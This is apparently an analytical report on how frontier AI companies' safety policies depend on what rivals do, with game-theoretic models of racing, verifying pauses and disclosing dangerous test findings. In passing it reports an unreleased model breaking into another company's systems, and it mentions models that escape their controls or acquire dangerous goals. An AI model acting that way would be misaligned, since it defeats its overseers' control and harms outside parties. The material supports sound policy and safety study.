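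OpenAI therefore has to know both what the rival's system can do and how well the rival protects it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a short version of the clause that mentions only a rival that releases a system. The full text also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. That would be much harder to confirm, because a competitor can't buy access to an in-house model and test it.

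OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership can act without it. The board can reverse the decision. The framework doesn't define rigorous confirmation or specify who should receive the information about OpenAI's remaining safeguards.

OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews also take rivals into account. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk already posed by other companies' deployed models, using public evidence of those companies' safeguards. This step doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public acknowledgement. OpenAI promises to publish any context that was decisive for a major deployment, but a belief about a rival could influence a close judgement without being decisive, and so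 might not be published.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra appeared to be reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced tighter safeguards and a temporary slowdown, but did not say what would happen to the marginal-risk clause. In September OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used the same three categories in November.

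### When Anthropic must hold back

Anthropic used to have a public commitment, described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company might have had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". However, a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

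On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that once AI can automate AI research, a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should make similar arguments about malicious employees and about AI systems that have acquired dangerous goals. But Anthropic itself plans only to work towards these ends, through measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour, and doesn't promise to stop if that work falls short.

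The policy's appendix restores a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this level may be close, although the policy uses a different baseline and adds further conditions.

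In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does.

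The appendix adds a weaker duty for individual precautions. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has found a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, normally make these judgements. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and uses that argument even in part, it must publish what it knows about how its current and future models and precautions compare with competitors'. It may redact trade secrets but must say so.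 The appendix does not require Anthropic to disclose that it looked for clear evidence of a lead and found none.

Uncertainty about what rivals are doing keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place, but it means Anthropic doesn't have to delay. OpenAI needs proof before it loosens its safeguards, while Anthropic needs proof before its duty to delay applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation requiring delay has arisen. A single careless competitor close to a highly capable model is enough to cancel both duties to delay, however careful the others are.

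In a clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But competitors can predict Anthropic's behaviour less reliably when pausing is optional than when it is required.

### Google DeepMind's broader condition

Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do much less good unless every developer of dangerously capable AI adopts them. For instance, guarding one company's model against theft achieves little if thieves can take an equally capable model from another company. Google DeepMind therefore presented these precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

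Google DeepMind's condition concerns rivals' precautions more than their relative position. Google's internal safety and compliance councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous threshold. But the framework sets no standard of evidence for judging what competitors have done, and it does not require Google DeepMind to announce when it omits a precaution because a competitor omitted it. Google DeepMind has left itself more room than the other two companies to act on a private belief about its rivals.

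### Two mistakes about a rival

A company can wrongly believe that a rival is level with it or behind it. The table shows what each mistake could change.

| Company | Wrongly thinks a rival is level | Wrongly thinks a rival is behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May weaken filters, monitoring or limits on access, if it also thinks the rival's safeguards are poor | Keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Has no duty to delay, unless all close rivals have strong precautions | Must delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument |
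| Google DeepMind | May leave out some precautions, if it thinks the rival lacks them | Has less reason to leave them out |

Suppose Anthropic has just built a highly capable model. Its public model is three months ahead of a rival's, and the new model is three months ahead of Anthropic's public one. Anthropic's true lead is therefore six months minus the rival's unreleased progress, which could be anywhere from zero to six months.

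If the rival has nothing in reserve, Anthropic could spend almost six months on safety and still be ahead. But it has no duty to use that time if it thinks the rival is level. A realistic chance that the rival has a six-month reserve is enough to remove the duty, because Anthropic would then lack clear evidence of a lead.

Now suppose the rival is level with Anthropic, but Anthropic is wrongly sure the rival has nothing in reserve. Anthropic must then hold back until it has a strong safety argument. If that takes four months, a rival that doesn't wait will be four months ahead, which is dangerous if the rival is careless. The duty ends once Anthropic learns the truth, so the observation lag caps the loss. The opposite mistake, believing in a secret model that doesn't exist, can last longer, because a rival with a secret model will probably release it eventually, but a rival without one may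 never do anything that settles the question.

For OpenAI, overestimating a rival is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose OpenAI wrongly concludes that a competitor's model is as good at cyberattacks as its own and has poor safeguards. It might then train its model to refuse fewer requests or give more people access to it, thinking that criminals already have an alternative. Since they don't, OpenAI's model becomes their best source of help. For a Critical model, OpenAI could also cut safeguards during development. These are expensive enough to make that tempting. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI underestimates the competitor, it keeps safeguards that prevent less harm than it thinks, which costs money but adds little danger.

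A company can also misjudge a rival's safeguards, even if it is right about the rival's capabilities. Suppose two companies both have safeguards rated 10, but each thinks the other's are 4 points weaker than they are. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each might lower its safeguards to one point above its estimate of the other's. Both would drop to 7. Each would then estimate the other's at 3 and drop to 4, and after another round both would be at 1. If they had accurate information about each other's safeguards, neither would have lowered its own.

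OpenAI's conditions should stop such a spiral early. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's weakness before acting, and the information it then shared would show the rival that OpenAI's safeguards were still at 7. A clause without these conditions lacks this check. But the conditions are hard to meet, because a company's safety practices are the hardest thing about it for outsiders to judge.

### The argument over the February 2026 change

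Anthropic dropped its pledge because it thought that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

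Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, also calls for developers to act together and for governments to make monitoring and coordination easier.

The strength of this argument depends on where the danger comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful team that drops out can let a reckless one win. In Gan's model, every company's research adds to the danger, so a company that stops removes its own share even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's reasoning fits the first model better. It is weaker for dangers that any developer could cause before the race ends, such as an in-house model that escapes its controls.

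Critics worry that the change will give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and raises the question "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, shares the concern about competitors but still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints. A pledge that Anthropic did not expect to keep would have misled its rivals about how it would behave.

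OpenAI's clause also drew criticism when the company introduced it (Fortune, 2025). Together, the two policies could let each company cite the other's conduct to justify weaker precautions without breaking its own policy. If OpenAI decided that Anthropic had deployed a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards. If OpenAI could then no longer make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would no longer have to match its competitors' precautions.

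The policies put some limits on this. OpenAI has to stay more careful than the rival it cites. Anthropic expects to carry out its own safety plan whatever others do, although it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. The same links can also raise standards, since Anthropic has to match its competitors if all of them are careful, and has to try to adopt a cheap improvement that any one of them finds. This resembles the strategy that did best at the highest risks in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, which was to start safely and then copy the other player. The simulated players always knew what the other had just done, whereas Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors making what it calls "legible demonstrations" of their safety work, so it has no duty to match good precautions that a competitor keeps secret.

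## Whether restraint can last when rivals cannot observe each other

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. If they meant what they said, Hassabis and Amodei will each hold back only if they can tell that their competitors are doing the same.

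### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Game theorists explain lasting cooperation between rivals with *repeated games*, in which the same players keep meeting and can punish a breach later. Suppose two developers are both holding back, and one secretly speeds up. It gains g a month for the L months before its rival notices. The rival then speeds up too, and from that point the cheat is ℓ a month worse off than if both had kept holding back.

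The *discount factor*, δ, is the value of a benefit next month as a share of its value now. Adding up the months, the breach brings in g(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and costs δ^L × ℓ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

g(1 − δ^L) ≤ δ^L × ℓ

The table shows the longest lag that satisfies this condition when g = 1. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Discount factor (δ) | Longest tolerable lag if ℓ = 2 | Longest tolerable lag if ℓ = 0.5 |
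|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 months | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 10 months | just under 4 months |
| 0.8 | 5 months | just under 2 months |

A company can have a low discount factor (δ) without being impatient. A developer that sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will win the race for good has a δ of about 0.9, even if it cares about the future as much as the present. If the end of the race seems closer, δ falls and the tolerable lag shrinks. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain near the end, when the models are also likely to be most dangerous.

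Detection rarely comes after a fixed lag. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies the same logic to sellers who agree to keep prices high and punish a price cut only if a signal reveals it. If a developer similarly has a fixed chance each month of discovering its rival's breach, then with δ = 0.9 and ℓ = 2, a chance of 5.6% is enough to deter cheating. Discovery would then take 18 months on average, well above the 10-month maximum for a fixed lag. The longer average wait still deters cheating because the rival can't rule out being discovered early.

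The pricing model assumes there are no false alarms. AI developers hear many rumours about each other, and a false rumour that ends restraint does as much damage as a real breach.

Cheating may also be less attractive than the illustration assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the common view that the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race or pause, and finds that a mutual pause becomes stable when the winner's advantage is small enough. Under some conditions the states are in a *trust game*, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to. Secret cheating then brings no gain,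 however long the lag, but each state still needs some reason to believe that the other has paused.

### A delay between building a model and showing it

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh derive the gains and losses from cheating instead of assuming them. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction v of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once either firm gets ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. If both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research, they face no danger.

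Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag. Only after L months does a firm's internal model become visible to its rival and start to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly goes at top speed gains a lead of L(1 − v) before its rival can react. If v is a half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of top-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap, because both firms have the same top speed.

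How much this matters depends on how dangerous racing is. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a simple case in which the rate of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. It assumes that v is a half and that firms discount the future by about 10% a month. A year of top-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profit by 3.3 and cuts its rival's profit by 45%.

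| Rate of disaster while racing (per year) | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | None |
| 0.35 | 2 months |
| 0.4 | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months |
| 0.6 or more | Any lag |

A disaster rate of 0.4 amounts to a one-in-three chance of disaster over a year. Below 0.3, the firms would rather race even if each could see everything the other did. At 0.6 or above, the danger is enough to make a firm hold back even if its rival would never catch it cheating. Visibility matters only between those rates, where a difference of a few months in how soon a firm detects cheating can decide the outcome. Even in that range, visibility only makes restraint possible, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag.

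In this game, an internal model has no effect until its release, but real developers use such models to speed up their research. If the game included that speedup, a hidden lead would grow faster than L(1 − v), and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter. But a dangerous internal model would also expose the cheating developer to disaster sooner, which would make cheating less attractive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the shared disaster affects every competitor's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a competitor decides whether to wait or deploy, and even a worse disaster would restrain nobody. This cancellation requires a competitor to expect the same disaster whether it waits or deploys. It fails for two firms that are both moving at a safe pace, because whichever one speeds up creates the danger.

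### When faster news makes restraint harder

*Racing to Ruin* examines how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. It assumes that each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and that further development becomes more dangerous as the technology advances. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still, because the first to stop knows that the other will see this and stop too.

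If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stops loses ground for a long time before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with time measured in years, the average delay must exceed 15 years before endless racing becomes an equilibrium. But the firms in that example discount the future at only 10% a year. At twelve times that rate, roughly the rate in the earlier illustrations, the threshold would be 15 months. When news is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, and under some further conditions they overshoot the safe stopping point by a time roughly proportional to the delay.

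So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Once firms have this suspicion, faster news can do harm.

Two firms can end a race by stopping together on an expected date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Before an expected joint stop, each firm has a reason to carry on a little longer to check that the other has stopped. When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, the risk of disaster during the long wait discourages this checking. Faster news shortens the wait, so both firms hold out for proof and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

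Suppose each firm in the example thinks its rival has an 8% chance of ever stopping. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

With the example's values, this trap applies only to firms that put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. If the firms discount the future twelve times as heavily, the same formulas give a range of 33% to 50%, which seems closer to the doubt real competitors might have about each other. A small improvement in visibility could then be worse than none, but a large one would help.

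### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either might secretly break the pause. Each can pay for monitoring that may uncover a breach, and a country that learns of one in time can restart its own programme.

At first, the leader has more time to react than its six-month lead suggests. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this share shrinks as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheats after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and after two years in only 5.7. An inspection system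 that takes up to ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Detection can deter a breach even when it is far from certain. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that the other fails to answer, and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being discovered in time for the other country to respond reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is roughly 2.5. As the time to react shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to maintain that chance, and it eventually costs more than a country gains from the pause. In the example, this happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

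These results cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause from 2035, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper or faster. A pause would be even harder to sustain between close rivals. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan acknowledges that the values behind these payoffs aren't based on evidence, so the dates show how the parts fit together and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Even a successful deterrent leaves a country exposed, because a rival that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on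 schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Some strategists favour a harsher punishment for a breach than resuming the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

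In the repeated game, a harsher punishment raises ℓ, so rivals can take longer to notice a violation and still deter it. With δ = 0.9 and g = 1, raising ℓ from 2 to 10 lengthens the tolerable lag from 10 months to almost 23. But sabotage works only if it comes before the project succeeds. If a secret project needs six months to reach a position that nobody can attack, rivals that take seven months to notice it can't deter it with any threat.

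The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. A state that relies on counts of chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in training methods or attack a project that posed no threat. A mistake on the scale of the missile gap would be far more dangerous under a policy of striking first.

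The threat of sabotage may also destroy the visibility it depends on. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its largest AI project has good reason to bury it, scatter it across many sites or deny that it exists. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections to reassure rivals, but a hostile state could also use an inspector's report to choose its targets.

Attacking a nuclear power might do the attacker more harm than it prevented, so rivals may not believe a threat to do it. Resuming development is a milder response, and a threat to do that is easier to believe. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its programme and 0.6 if it continues to wait. Gan also cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that new technology can make deterrence temporary. For example, a state might develop AI that protects its data centres from the cyberattacks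 its rivals had been counting on.

### What rivals could check in autumn 2026

Both leading American companies held something back in autumn 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become.

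Competitors could see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but not whether OpenAI was using it in-house or had slowed its research. OpenAI had already gained from using an earlier Astra model before releasing it, so a suspicious rival could conclude that OpenAI had cancelled the release but was secretly speeding up its research.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research went on. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow it enough to steer it safely.

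This delay is even harder for a competitor to check, because a training run that hasn't started leaves no trace outside the company. The next model may come out later than Anthropic intended, but outsiders don't know the original schedule. Embedded evaluators could confirm the delay if Anthropic let them report it. Otherwise, the six weeks will probably be over before rivals have any evidence of whether Anthropic kept its word, so they can hardly reward it by holding back themselves.

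Because the delay is short, Anthropic can also accept it without observing its rivals. In Gan's model, a country that pauses is exposed only until it detects and responds to a breach or until the pause ends, whichever comes first. A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by at most about six weeks, whatever OpenAI is doing. The safety gain may be equally small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

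Amodei hopes restraint will also spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This can work without anyone having to catch or punish cheats. But it rewards only practices that job candidates hear about, and a company could advertise a precaution without following it closely.

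Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's appeal. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example pulls competitors into both races.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, a step that outsiders can observe. The pause may keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but it lengthens the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because rivals usually learn what a company can do when its models go on sale. Unless Anthropic reveals its progress in some other way, the pause makes it harder for competitors to trust that Anthropic is holding back, and gives them less reason to hold back themselves.

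## When a developer reveals or hides a lead

A developer can announce what a model can do without bringing it to market. Most race models fix in advance what competitors know about each other, but a real developer with a lead has some choice about what its rivals know. It has a reason to announce the lead if it expects the news to make them give up, and a reason to hide it if it expects them to speed up. Economists have mostly studied this choice among firms racing for patents.

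### Announcing a lead to discourage a rival

*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) describes how a firm may announce a pending patent application to influence what a follower sells and researches. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, analyzes when such announcements benefit a firm. In the model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each decides at every moment how hard to work. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing its methods, much as SpaceX shows what a rocket can do by launching it, but it can't prove that it hasn't made one.

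News of a success discourages a rival that is behind but makes one that is level work harder. Kocourek's equations for a race in which both firms see everything show roughly how large these effects are. When research is fairly difficult, a firm still looking for its first breakthrough works about 29% less hard once its rival has made one. A firm that has already made its own works about 36% harder when its rival draws level. An announcement therefore helps the firm that makes it only if the rival is behind and likely to stay there. Announcing also leaves the firm knowing less than its rival, because a rival that hears the news will never announce its own success.

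The choice depends on what Kocourek calls research difficulty,

r′ = αr/v

where α sets the cost of effort, r is how heavily firms discount the future, and v is the value of the patent. If r′ is above about 0.17, a firm announces its first breakthrough immediately. Below about 0.11 it never does, because it expects its rival to catch up soon. Between those values each firm would rather the other announced first, so each announces only some of the time and eventually stops announcing at all.

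Because v is in the denominator, a larger prize favours secrecy. Multiplying the prize by ten lowers r′ from 0.5 to 0.05, so a firm that would have announced at once never announces. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies firms that can disclose a technology that speeds up the final innovation, and also finds that very strong rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. Both models suggest that AI developers will publish less if they come to believe that the first to automate AI research will win everything.

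Kocourek has since developed the work with Kováč in a 2026 paper on when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. The 2021 version leaves out the possibility that an announcement leaks technology or shows rivals that a problem can be solved, both of which matter in AI.

### Hiding a lead to avoid pursuit

In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), neither firm knows whether the first stage of the research is possible. Suppose a firm initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and that success would take a year on average if so. After two years of failure, the firm should lower its estimate to about 12%, based only on its own experience. If a rival then proves that it has succeeded, the estimate rises to 100%, and a firm that was about to quit may continue.

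The same announcement also shows that the rival is ahead, which is discouraging. Ding, Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that have both encouraging and discouraging effects, and find that firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger. In AI the encouraging effect can be strong, because developers use similar methods and can redirect computing power within days, as OpenAI did when it heard the rumour that led it to Navier–Stokes.

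Firms may be more willing to be open if they decide before they know who is ahead. In Baik and Kim (2025), also summarised by Ding, two competing firms choose in advance whether to commit to disclosing their research spending, and both do. But disclosing spending reveals less than disclosing the abilities of an unreleased model, and a developer that later pulls ahead may regret committing to either.

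Drug companies offer some evidence of how firms behave without such a commitment. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report the results of its own clinical trials. Those results concern a drug's quality and safety as well as the firm's progress, so competition can lead firms to withhold information that the public needs to stay safe. AI developers face a similar conflict when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

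### A warning that reaches defenders and rivals

Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, modelled that conflict in November 2026. In Ding's model, a developer tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability, such as an ability to break into common software. The developer can publish this finding or keep quiet. Publishing it prompts outsiders to protect themselves, for example by repairing the software. It also informs a rival, which then decides whether to bring forward its next big research investment.

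The warning makes pursuit less attractive to the rival, because proof of the danger makes rushing look riskier. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the developer has reached an important milestone. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, so if the developer has reached that milestone, the rival gains more by speeding up.

The table defines the model's symbols and gives values for an example.

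| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability the rival must assign to the developer being advanced before pursuit pays | 0.4 |
| K_L | Loss that pursuit causes a less advanced developer | 1 |
| K_H | Loss that pursuit causes an advanced developer | 2 |
| C | Highest possible cost of reporting | 5 |
| b | Reward for reporting, including the benefit of a lower accident risk | 1.4 or 2.1 |

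Reporting also has a cost, since the developer has to pay for independent checks and remove details that would help attackers. The cost is equally likely to take any value between 0 and C. If the rival responds to a warning with pursuit with probability x, a developer reports when its cost is below b − Kx, where K is its own loss from pursuit. The share of findings that developers of each kind report is therefore

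(b − Kx)/C

Advanced developers report less often because they have more to lose.

Suppose b = 1.4 and the rival never pursues. Both kinds of developer would then report 28% of their findings, and the rival would believe that a developer issuing a warning had a 60% chance of being advanced. Pursuit is worthwhile above 40%, so the rival would want to pursue. If it always pursued, no advanced developer would report, because the loss of 2 is larger than the reward. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, so the rival would have no reason to pursue.

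The two sides' choices are consistent only when the rival pursues after half of all warnings. Advanced developers then report 8% of their findings and others report 18%. Out of 1,000 findings, 600 belong to advanced developers, who issue 48 warnings, and 400 belong to the others, who issue 72. Advanced developers therefore issue 40% of the 120 warnings, the share at which the rival is indifferent between pursuing and keeping to its schedule.

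### Why a larger reward leaves the rival's belief unchanged

If b rose to 2.1 and the rival still pursued after half of warnings, advanced developers would report 22% of their findings and others 32%, and about 51% of warnings would come from advanced developers. Pursuit would then benefit the rival, so it would pursue more often, and some advanced developers would stop reporting again. This adjustment ends when the rival pursues after 75% of warnings. Advanced developers then report 12% of findings and others 27%, so 72 of 180 warnings come from advanced developers, which is again 40%.

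The rival's belief returns to 40% because any other belief would make it always pursue or never pursue. More generally, when q is above u, pursuit follows a share b/b† of warnings, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

In the example, b† is 2.8, and every warning leads to pursuit once the reward reaches that level. If q is no higher than u, warnings never lead to pursuit.

Raising the reward by half increases the number of warnings by half, from 120 to 180, but more than doubles the number that lead to pursuit, from 60 to 135. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of developers, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

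The figure is exactly 40% only if the rival has a single known threshold. Ding also considers rivals that differ in how easily they can speed up, perhaps because some have spare computing power. A larger reward then raises the rival's belief a little, but it still leads to more warnings and more frequent pursuit. This version is also easier to believe, because it assumes that the developer doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, rather than that executives choose at random.

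### When voluntary warnings reduce accidents

A warning prompts protection, which lowers the chance of an accident, but it may also provoke pursuit, which raises it. If protection lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 5, warnings reduce the risk overall as long as fewer than 60% of them lead to pursuit.

If a developer's only reason to report is to prevent a shared accident, its voluntary warnings always help. Reporting burdens the developer and may reduce its lead, so it reports only if it expects the warning to make an accident less likely, even after counting the risk from rivals' pursuit. Ding calls this a revealed-preference guarantee, because the developer's willingness to accept these losses is evidence that the warning does more good than harm.

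An outside reward removes the guarantee, because a developer may then report to get the reward. In the example, suppose the developer values each percentage point of accident risk it avoids at 0.2. The protection is then worth 0.6 to it, and any benefit beyond that has to come from an outside reward.

| Outside reward | Total reward (b) | Warnings per 10,000 findings | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accidents per 10,000 findings |
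|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 514 | 21% | −10 |
| 0.24 | 0.84 | 720 | 30% | −11 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1,200 | 50% | −6 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 1,800 | 75% | +14 |

A small subsidy leads developers to share useful warnings they would otherwise withhold, but here the best subsidy prevents only about one more accident than no subsidy. Ding shows that a subsidy reduces risk only if the developer bears a small enough share of an accident's cost. Otherwise, any subsidy makes accidents more likely.

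Bobtcheff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, which studies firms that compete to invest first in a risky project. They find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, and that pushing every firm towards disclosure can backfire when competition is severe. They judge policies by overall economic welfare and don't consider accidents.

Making publication compulsory would be worse still in the example. The rival would know that developers no longer chose whether to issue warnings, so its belief would be 60% and it would respond to every warning with pursuit. Accidents would rise by 200 per 10,000 findings. A real law might also lead developers to run fewer tests, since they would have to publish every dangerous finding.

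These results assume that an accident would harm both companies. If the warning protects the developer's own customers while pursuit endangers other people, the developer may report even when the total risk rises. The results also assume that pursuit adds more risk than the warning removes. If the two numbers were reversed, so that the warning removed 5 points of risk and pursuit added 3, a warning would reduce total risk even if pursuit always followed it.

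When the reward is smaller than K_L, as in the table's first two rows, another possible outcome is that nobody warns. The rival assumes that any warning comes from an advanced developer and would always pursue, so every developer stays silent. Ding considers this outcome fragile because a less advanced developer has more to gain from warning, so the rival should conclude that an unexpected warning came from one.

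### What a confidential channel changes

A developer might also report a danger to defenders without its rival finding out. Suppose a confidential report lowers the accident risk by 2 points, and a public warning, which reaches more defenders, lowers it by 3. Suppose also that both earn the outside reward of 1.5 that did harm in the last row of the table. The confidential report is then worth 1.9 to the developer, and the public warning is worth 2.1.

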